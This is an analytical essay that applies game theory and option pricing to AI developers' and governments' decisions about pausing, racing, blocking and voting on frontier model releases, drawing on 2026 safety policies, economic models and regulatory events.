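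The clause may even encourage developers to wait for a rival to release a dangerous model first, because their own policies would then require cheaper safeguards. If several developers adopted the same clause, they could all end up waiting, and the least scrupulous would probably release first.

The clause may not last in its current form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger level. At that level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rival clause also applies at that level, so a competitor's conduct could in principle loosen the requirements for resuming development as well as for release.

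Anthropic's change went further because it concerned a promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and moved away from that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

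This is close to Tan's saviour premium. It assumes that rivals will progress whether or not the developer stops, and that they are less careful, so stopping alone gives up influence without preventing the harm. Both assumptions might be correct, but every developer has an interest in believing them about the others. Tan's formula also omits a drawback of Anthropic's position. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a careful leader may leave its rivals, and itself, less time for safety research.

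The change was smaller than some headlines suggested. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The pause had always depended partly on what rivals did, although many readers had taken it as binding. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

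Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, then unilaterally delayed its next model nine months later. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A written commitment is therefore an unreliable guide to what a developer will do, since a developer may abandon a commitment to pause or delay a model without one. A rival estimating q, the chance that a competitor will deploy, probably gets better evidence from a delay that has already hurt the competitor's business than from a policy the competitor can revise.

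## Pauses that depend on a rival also pausing

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a "slightly slower pace" of AI progress might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei, on the same stage, said he wished the world had five to ten years. When the moderator suggested he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. The World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript attributes the closing remark that slower progress "would be better for the world" to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's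 too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. Transformer also reports that Hassabis, asked on another panel whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, said "I think so."

Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. But Hassabis said he would stop if everyone else did, which describes a different situation. To see the difference, suppose two developers have models so alike that either both are dangerous or neither is. As before, a developer gains 1 from releasing a safe model, but now both developers lose 9 if either releases a dangerous one. A developer that continues while its rival pauses gains 2 if the models are safe, because it has the market to itself.

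Both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint release if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, though, each would continue if the other paused, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 18 percent, each wants to pause if the other does. If the other continues, pausing gives up the gain without preventing any harm.

How likely danger must be before a developer should pause therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If the rival is certain to pause, an 18 percent chance of danger is enough. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of pausing, the threshold is 25 percent, and if it has a 10 percent chance, the threshold is 55 percent.

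*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two nearly equal states race if they fear losing the lead more than they fear catastrophe. If catastrophe would be worse, a joint pause and a joint race can both be stable, and the outcome depends on trust between the states. If it would be worse still, each state pauses whatever the other does.

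### How one firm can end a race

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result than Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 model of preemption. In the new model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it has already built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. While either firm is still advancing, this risk depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, and it disappears once both have stopped.

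Consider a firm that might advance for one more moment while its rival stands still. The advance would raise all its later profits by a small percentage, but it might also destroy all of them. Because both effects apply to the same stream of profits, the size of that stream and the interest rate cancel out. The firm should advance only as long as

proportional gain in profit per year > yearly hazard of disaster

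Let τ be the date when, for firms that are level with each other, the gain from advancing equals the risk. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past τ. If one stops at τ, the other stops too, because it would risk more than it would gain by advancing. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race at τ by stopping. Continuing past τ isn't worth the risk even if the rival has stopped, and a firm that continues is even worse off if its rival keeps advancing too.

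One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. A firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, earns an income proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy))

The first factor is the size of the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology at the rate β. The second is the firm's share of it, and γ measures how much that share depends on being ahead. For firms that are level, advancing raises profit at a rate of β + γ/2. If the hazard is λ₀e^(κt), then

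τ = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, and time measured in years, advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.8 a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after 3.5 years, when both firms stop.

This restraint is very limited, because by then the chance that disaster has already struck is 78 percent. If the firms could sign a binding agreement, they would stop after one year, when the chance of disaster is 22 percent. Advancing together leaves their market shares unchanged and raises profit at a rate of only 0.3, so they have much less reason to continue when they decide jointly. If the market were always split evenly (γ = 0), they would stop after one year even without an agreement, so the extra two and a half years come entirely from each firm's wish to take customers from the other.

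### Why this race stops and a preemption race doesn't

In a preemption race, the first firm to move takes something its rival can't get back, and holding back gives the rival no reason to do the same. The race in *Racing to Ruin* has no final prize, and each step forward increases the risk to the firm that takes it. In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out because a country faces the same risk whether it leads or follows. The loss still counts in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that stops leads its rival to stop too, which removes the rest of the risk.

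This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm should then compare its gain from advancing with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising and r is the interest rate. In the market-share example, this ratio can never exceed 0.4, half the gain of 0.8 from advancing, so there is no date by which the firms have to stop. A severe but constant danger would give them no reason to stop. Pausing AI development would probably remove some of the danger but not all of it, since a finished model can still be stolen or misused during a pause.

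The firms also know exactly how high the hazard is, so they have no reason to wait for news, and τ is a break-even level with no waiting premium. τ comes from a danger that grows as the technology improves, without any outside deadline.

### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

Outsiders may not notice quickly that a company has stopped training larger models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. In their example, the hazard is so high from the start that both firms would stop immediately if each could see without delay whether the other had stopped. A race would end in disaster after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The table applies their formulas to three average delays and gives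 values in years of current profit.

| What the firm does | One month's delay | One year's delay | 15 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same time as its rival | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continues until it learns that its rival has stopped | 9.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Stops first and waits for its rival to notice | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 years, racing forever is better for a firm than stopping first, and an endless race is one of the equilibria. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But each firm would rather stop second, so the race can continue past the point where both would like it to end.

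The overshoot is short when news arrives quickly. If news takes a month to arrive, a firm gains about 0.5 by stopping second, while each month that both continue reduces the value of a joint stop by about 0.6. A firm should therefore hold out only if its rival is likely to stop within about a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, as long as competition keeps hurting the firms and the hazard stays bounded.

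### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Distrust can do more harm than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a sensible firm that believed the hazard was low would behave the same way. With an average delay of two years, the example gives these results.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
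|---|---|
| Below 9% | Only an endless race |
| 9–17% | An immediate joint stop or an endless race |
| Above 17% | An endless race between two willing firms becomes unlikely |

If two firms are both willing to pause, and each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing, they will race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

These trust thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme danger. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas would give an endless race whenever the firms' trust in each other was below 38 percent. Agreement about the danger may therefore matter as much as goodwill, since it lowers the amount of trust each firm needs before it is willing to stop.

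Better monitoring doesn't always help, and when rivals trust each other very little, an incomplete inspection system could be worse than none. Suppose each firm gives the other an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If a firm would take more than about 2.3 years on average to learn whether its rival had stopped, both can stop on an agreed date, because a firm that kept going to check would run a large risk before it found out. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm is tempted to wait and check, so the agreement fails and the race never ends. A firm is willing to stop first only if the delay is below about seven months.

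### Hidden progress and the threat to resume

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, whereas a firm in the *Racing to Ruin* model stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that τ is no longer an upper limit once a firm can resume. Threats to resume can support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can each change speed at any time. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading model is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving exactly as fast as safety research does. Amodei called for this kind of pacing in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

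Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at 20 percent a year, while its rival's progress lowers that profit at 10 percent. Safety moves at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both firms would rather race together than pace together, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing together. If it is above 10 percent, a firm would slow down even beside a rival that always races, so racing at every stage isn't stable. Between those values, both pacing and racing are stable, and each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race if it sees the other speed up.

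That threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only what a company could do some time ago. A firm that breaks the understanding can race unseen throughout that lag and keep the lead it gains. Using the same numbers, the table shows the longest lag between finishing and releasing a model that still lets the firms pace together.

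| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Long private testing gives a developer better evidence about its own model but leaves rivals unsure of what the developer has. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators track their internal models, which would let them test for longer without leaving rivals uncertain. Their analysis probably understates the need for such evaluators, because it assumes that an AI model can do no harm before release.

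### A pause that creates its own deadline

States have the same problem on a larger scale. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a 36-month pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models but continue safety research. The agreement hardly matters in the first year, because a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone and to 27 percent if both pause. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3 percent if it lasts 36.

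Those figures assume that the first country to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If that country can't, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

The agreement becomes harder to keep because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. A country that secretly resumes development therefore progresses faster the later it starts. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI models if it breaks the agreement on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waits until month 24, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

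Inspections have to find the secret program within that time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, since

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

If inspectors would discover a secret program at a rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within the w months available is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving w doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from having a pause instead of a race.

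| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. If they also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5, because safer cooperation makes complying more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. After that, the restart scheduled for month 36 would come before a secret program could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

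Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its program, or if computing power doubles every three months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The agreement also can't start if the cost of monitoring doubles.

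All these dates, including month 18.9, depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values the countries place on survival and on strategic control, and the monitoring cost is illustrative. The example also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. The more reliable conclusion is that the time to respond shrinks as long as computing power keeps growing, which is a good reason for an agreement to limit chips as well as training.

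When the scenario's own risks replace the assumed ones, the agreement also has an earliest start date. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to stay paused even if it caught the follower cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear discovery until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation can last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

An option's expiry date stops mattering once the holder exercises the option, but for a joint pause, the countdown to expiry starts when the pause does. The approaching date makes the pause harder to continue without reducing the evidence needed to start it.

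One remedy is for the countries to agree from the start to resume by about month 25.8, when a secret program begun at month 18.9 would catch up. A program begun later couldn't catch up before the pause ended, and the countries could still deter earlier cheating. With the same payoffs, a two-year pause could therefore last its full term when a three-year pause could not. The payoffs might well be lower, though, because a shorter pause leaves less time for safety research.

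Gan's dates could also be too late, because the model solves each date separately and keeps the value of cooperation fixed. A country that expects the agreement to collapse at month 18.9 has less to gain from it at month 17, so it may leave before the inspections become too expensive.

### Waiting for the last day

A final date can also change what happens when each side wants the other to stop first. Ken Hendricks, Andrew Weiss and Charles Wilson analyzed such wars of attrition in 1988. They found that when the war has a known end date, there can be a period in which nobody acts, followed by a rush on the last day.

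Suppose two developers are racing, and each loses 1 point for every week that both continue. Whoever stops second gains 10 points more than whoever stops first. A treaty will make both stop on a known date, and stopping together is worth 8 points more to each than stopping first. In the last eight weeks before that date, neither developer should stop, because each would lose less by waiting than the 8 points it would gain from stopping together.

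If the governments announce the treaty eight weeks ahead, both developers race for the full eight weeks and then stop on the same day. Without a treaty, each would have about a 10 percent chance of stopping each week, and the first stop would come after five weeks on average. Promising a joint pause can therefore prolong a race. If the governments announce it 20 weeks ahead, each developer may still stop during the first 12 weeks, and there is a 91 percent chance that at least one does. If neither has stopped by then, both continue until the treaty takes effect. To avoid prolonging the race, a government could guarantee that a developer that stops early will be no worse off than one that waits for the treaty.

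A closing date for releases can have the same effect if each developer hopes to learn from the other's launch. Each may keep waiting as the date approaches, even though the payoff needed to justify exercising an ordinary option falls as it nears expiry. If both wait until the last day and launch together, neither learns anything from the other before deciding.

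## When several parties can deploy, block or vote

A group can choose badly when its members' interests conflict, as when two developers each hope the other will launch first, but also when everyone in it wants the same outcome. A stock option has a single holder, who estimates what exercising it is worth. When five developers have similar models, each makes its own estimate of what launching is worth, and whether such a model reaches the public depends on whose estimate counts.

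### When the most optimistic party decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Every member cares only about the common good and acts if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. Because the estimates contain random errors, a harmful action will look good to some members. The member with the highest estimate decides for everyone and has probably overestimated the value. The name "unilateralist's curse" alludes to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay.

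If each of N members independently has a chance p of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a release would be harmful by one standard deviation of the developers' estimation errors. A developer that releases only if its estimate is at least 0.64 standard deviations above break-even has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing. With five such developers and independent errors, the chance that at least one releases is 23 percent. If an approaching deadline lowers the margin to 0.04, each developer's chance rises to 15 percent and the group's to 56 percent, even though each has only given up its waiting premium, as the holder of an expiring option should.

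These figures assume independent errors. Developers use similar tests and training methods, so their errors probably overlap.

| Correlation between developers' errors | Group's chance if each has 5% | Group's chance if each has 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. If all five developers rely on tests that miss the same flaw, five favorable results provide little more evidence of safety than one.

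A joint pause has the reverse problem, because any one developer can block it. If each of five developers has a 15 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 56 percent of the time, even without the rivalry that makes real pauses hard to arrange. As the last chance to pause approaches, each developer should accept weaker evidence of danger. If that lowers each one's chance of wrongly refusing from 15 to 5 percent, the pause fails 23 percent of the time.

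Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties first share their data and reasoning, although sharing details of a dangerous capability can be harmful. A party that can't consult the others can ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic, and act only if the action still seems worthwhile. In one of their examples, a party acting alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two parties should require an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require 1. A developer with three peers therefore shouldn't lower its hurdle to its own break-even level, even on the last day. Unlike a waiting premium, this extra margin corrects for optimism and would be needed even if nobody could learn anything more.

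The parties can also leave the decision to the group, whatever they privately believe. A majority vote does well in the paper's calculations. Even letting the tallest person decide removes the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) to discuss its safety together, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

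Deferring to national law doesn't help when an action affects the whole world, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. A vote among the parties able to act excludes those that didn't develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous.

A more general objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly. That defense seems strongest for warnings about danger and weakest for irreversible acts such as publishing a model's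 weights.

In the United States, the written rules of 2026 mostly leave the decision to each developer. An executive order of June 2 created a government review of the most capable models before release. But the order says it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

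Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that a voluntary review can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer is likely to be the most optimistic one, whose decision matters most. Under the order, developers are still expected to give the government certain models 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, according to another Just Security article. Officials who see several developers' models could notice when one developer's judgment differs from the others', but a voluntary review gives them no power to stop that developer.

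### When a regulator can block

A regulator that can block a release resembles an option seller who can cancel the option. Kifer (2000), in *Game options*, introduced such contracts, in which the seller can cancel at any time by paying the holder a penalty. Kühn and Kyprianou (2007), in *Callable Puts as Composite Exotic Options*, worked out when the seller of a put with an expiry date should cancel it. They compare such a put to deposit insurance. The insurer has in effect sold the bank a put on its own assets, and can cancel that put by closing the bank.

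A seller who cancels owes the holder what immediate exercise would pay, plus the penalty. Canceling therefore saves only the option's time value, the amount by which the option is worth more than immediate exercise. Time value is highest when the stock trades at the strike price, so the seller should cancel only at that price. Time value also shrinks as expiry approaches, while the penalty stays the same.

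Suppose the strike is $100, the interest rate is 4 percent and the volatility is 20 percent. When the stock is at $100, the put is worth more than $6 with a year left and about $2 with 26 days left. With a $2 penalty, the seller should cancel if the stock reaches $100 with more than 26 days left, but should never cancel after that. With a $7 penalty, the seller of a one-year put should never cancel, so the holder has an ordinary American option. *Perpetual Cancellable American Call Option* (2010) finds a similar limit for calls that never expire. In Pindyck's benchmark, the seller of such a call would never cancel if the penalty exceeded a quarter of the strike.

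A regulator has much more to gain from blocking a release just before its window closes than a seller has from canceling just before expiry. If the stock is at $90 a day before expiry, the seller will owe about $10 whether or not it cancels, so paying a penalty achieves almost nothing. A regulator that blocks a dangerous model prevents all the harm from its release, including harm that would have continued for years after the window closed. A developer therefore still has to worry about a block in the last weeks of the window.

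Take the earlier release example, in which a safe model brings a gain of 1 and an unsafe one a loss of 9. Let x be the probability that the model is unsafe and q the probability that the developer will release it if the regulator does nothing. If blocking costs 0.5 in lawsuits and lost trust, it is worthwhile when

q × (9x − (1 − x)) > 0.5

If the developer is certain to release the model, the regulator should block it when the probability of danger is above 15 percent. This threshold rises to 20 percent if the probability of release, q, is one half, and to 60 percent if q is one tenth.

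The time left affects this calculation only through q. A developer with a finished model may well release it on the last day, so q can stay high until the end. If the developer can't finish in time, q falls toward zero and blocking stops being worthwhile, as canceling does for the seller of a put. While the release isn't imminent, the regulator also has a reason to wait for better evidence, which raises its hurdle for blocking. That hurdle falls toward 15 percent as the release date approaches, so blocking becomes easier to justify at the stage when a seller would stop canceling.

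The main American example in 2026 was the export control imposed on Anthropic's models after release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban included its own foreign employees and forced the company to disable both models for every customer.

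Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the abilities this workaround exposed were already widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the block prevented little harm. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The government relaxed the controls within three weeks. A June 26 letter let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again and noted that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

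In Kifer's contracts, the seller pays the penalty to the holder. An export control involves no such payment, and most of the immediate losses from this one fell on Anthropic and its customers. A government that loses little by blocking a deployment may do so on weak evidence. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Such requirements would work somewhat like a penalty by discouraging unjustified blocks. They could also delay justified ones, which matters most when a release is days away.

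The threat of a block can be enough to delay a release. The Center for American Progress reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch in July. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

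Congress has considered two proposals for clearer powers, neither of which is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

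The EU already has such a power, and the Commission keeps it after a developer releases a model because it can still request a recall. The European Commission's *Article 93* page and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explain that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, may first open a dialogue with the developer.

### How many votes a release should need

A committee vote could keep either the most optimistic developer or the most cautious regulator from deciding alone. Suppose five members share the gains and losses from the earlier release example and are each 90 percent sure that a model is safe. Each runs an independent test, which 95 percent of safe models and 50 percent of unsafe models pass, and votes for release if the model passes. The table shows how the result depends on the number of votes required.

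| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can deploy) | 100% | 97% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100% | 81% | 0.17 |
| 3 (simple majority) | 99.9% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 0.71 |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 77% | 3% | 0.67 |

A single member deciding alone would have an expected gain of about 0.4. If any one of the five can deploy, the expected gain falls to nearly zero, because an unsafe model has five chances to pass a test instead of one. If the five tests always gave the same result, the expected gain would be about 0.4 under every rule in the table.

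A simple majority is too lenient here because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. After three passes and two failures, the model is 38 percent likely to be safe, yet a majority vote would release it. After four passes and one failure, it is 92 percent likely to be safe, slightly above break-even.

Whether four votes should be enough depends on the time left. If the committee can run another round of five tests, and the delay again reduces later gains and losses by 10 percent, waiting after four passes is worth 0.69 and releasing immediately is worth 0.21. After five passes, the model is 99.6 percent likely to be safe, and the committee should release it at once. The best rule is therefore to require all five votes while there is time to finish another round, and four of the five on the last day. A veto only delays the release of a safe model when another round is possible, but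 on the last day it prevents the release permanently.

If members vote under unanimity without sharing their results, a member whose test failed can change the outcome only if the other four members' tests passed. On the last day, that member should reason that the model is 92 percent likely to be safe and vote for release. But if every member reasons this way, nobody vetoes a release, and the tests have no effect on the vote. The committee can avoid this by discussing the results before it votes.

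### When the members have different interests

A decision can benefit some members of a group and harm others. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) studies voters who repeatedly choose between a safe policy and a risky one that helps only some of them. They have to try the risky policy to find out whom it helps.

Suppose three countries are deciding together whether to allow a new kind of AI agent. The existing policy is worth 1 a year to each country. The agents would be worth 1.3 a year to a country they suit and nothing to one they don't. Each country has an independent 50% chance of being one they suit. A brief trial would reveal, at no cost, which countries the agents suit, and the countries would then vote on a permanent policy.

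Under majority rule, the trial has an expected value of 0.99 a year to each country. All three reject it, even though it would give them free information, because of the risk of what Strulovici calls the loser trap, in which a majority of winners imposes the policy on everyone else. If allowing the agents requires unanimity, the trial is worth 1.04, and all three accept it. But unanimity increases the opposite risk, winner frustration, in which countries that benefit can't keep the policy. If the agents were worth 2 to a country they suit, the trial would be worth 1.25 under majority rule and only 1.13 under unanimity.

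In Strulovici's main model, successes arrive at random and reveal who benefits from the risky policy. Majority rule never tries the policy for too long in this model, but may abandon it too early. In one of his numerical examples, a single decision maker would continue until the chance of benefiting fell to 1 percent, while a very large group would stop at 10 percent. The group acts as if it had nothing to learn because each voter has almost no control over later decisions.

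This result applies only partly to AI. It concerns learning from use rather than testing before release, and it disappears if all voters gain or lose together, as they might in a global catastrophe. It is more relevant to effects on jobs or national industries, which differ between countries. Strulovici finds that a trial can also last too long when voters learn about its effects through harm to some of them, because a majority that has not yet been harmed ignores those who have.

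Strulovici's model has no deadline, but he considers voters who must commit to one policy forever. They choose the risky policy only if its expected payoff is higher, which in the same example requires at least a 10 percent chance of benefiting. For a single decision maker, a final date would therefore raise the required chance from 1 percent to 10 percent, because it would leave no time to use what a trial revealed. A very large group already stops at about 10 percent, so the date would change little for it.

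The best voting rule also changes in the opposite direction from the five testers' rule. Strulovici proves that the group can get the best overall result by gradually increasing the number of votes needed to continue the risky policy. If the policy is good for enough people, more of them should have discovered this as time passes. For the testers, the required number falls on the last day because they can't run any more tests.

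Real voters may not behave as either calculation assumes. *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a similar model, found that groups using simple majority rule did better than groups using the theoretically best rule, which barred votes partway through a trial.

The European Commission, which has the power to recall a model, is a committee of this kind. Under the EU treaties, the Commission acts by a majority of its members, currently 14 of 27, although it usually decides by consensus and can delegate decisions. Its members must serve the EU's general interest, so in principle they resemble the five testers more than Strulovici's voters.

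However, the Commission votes on whether to block a model, not whether to release it, so the model stays available unless a majority objects. Among the five testers, requiring three votes to block would give the same results as requiring three votes to release. Requiring all five to agree on a block would give the same results as letting any one of them deploy. If a vote to block fails, the Commission can vote again on a hosted model, but if the developer publishes the weights before then, a later majority can't recall the copies.
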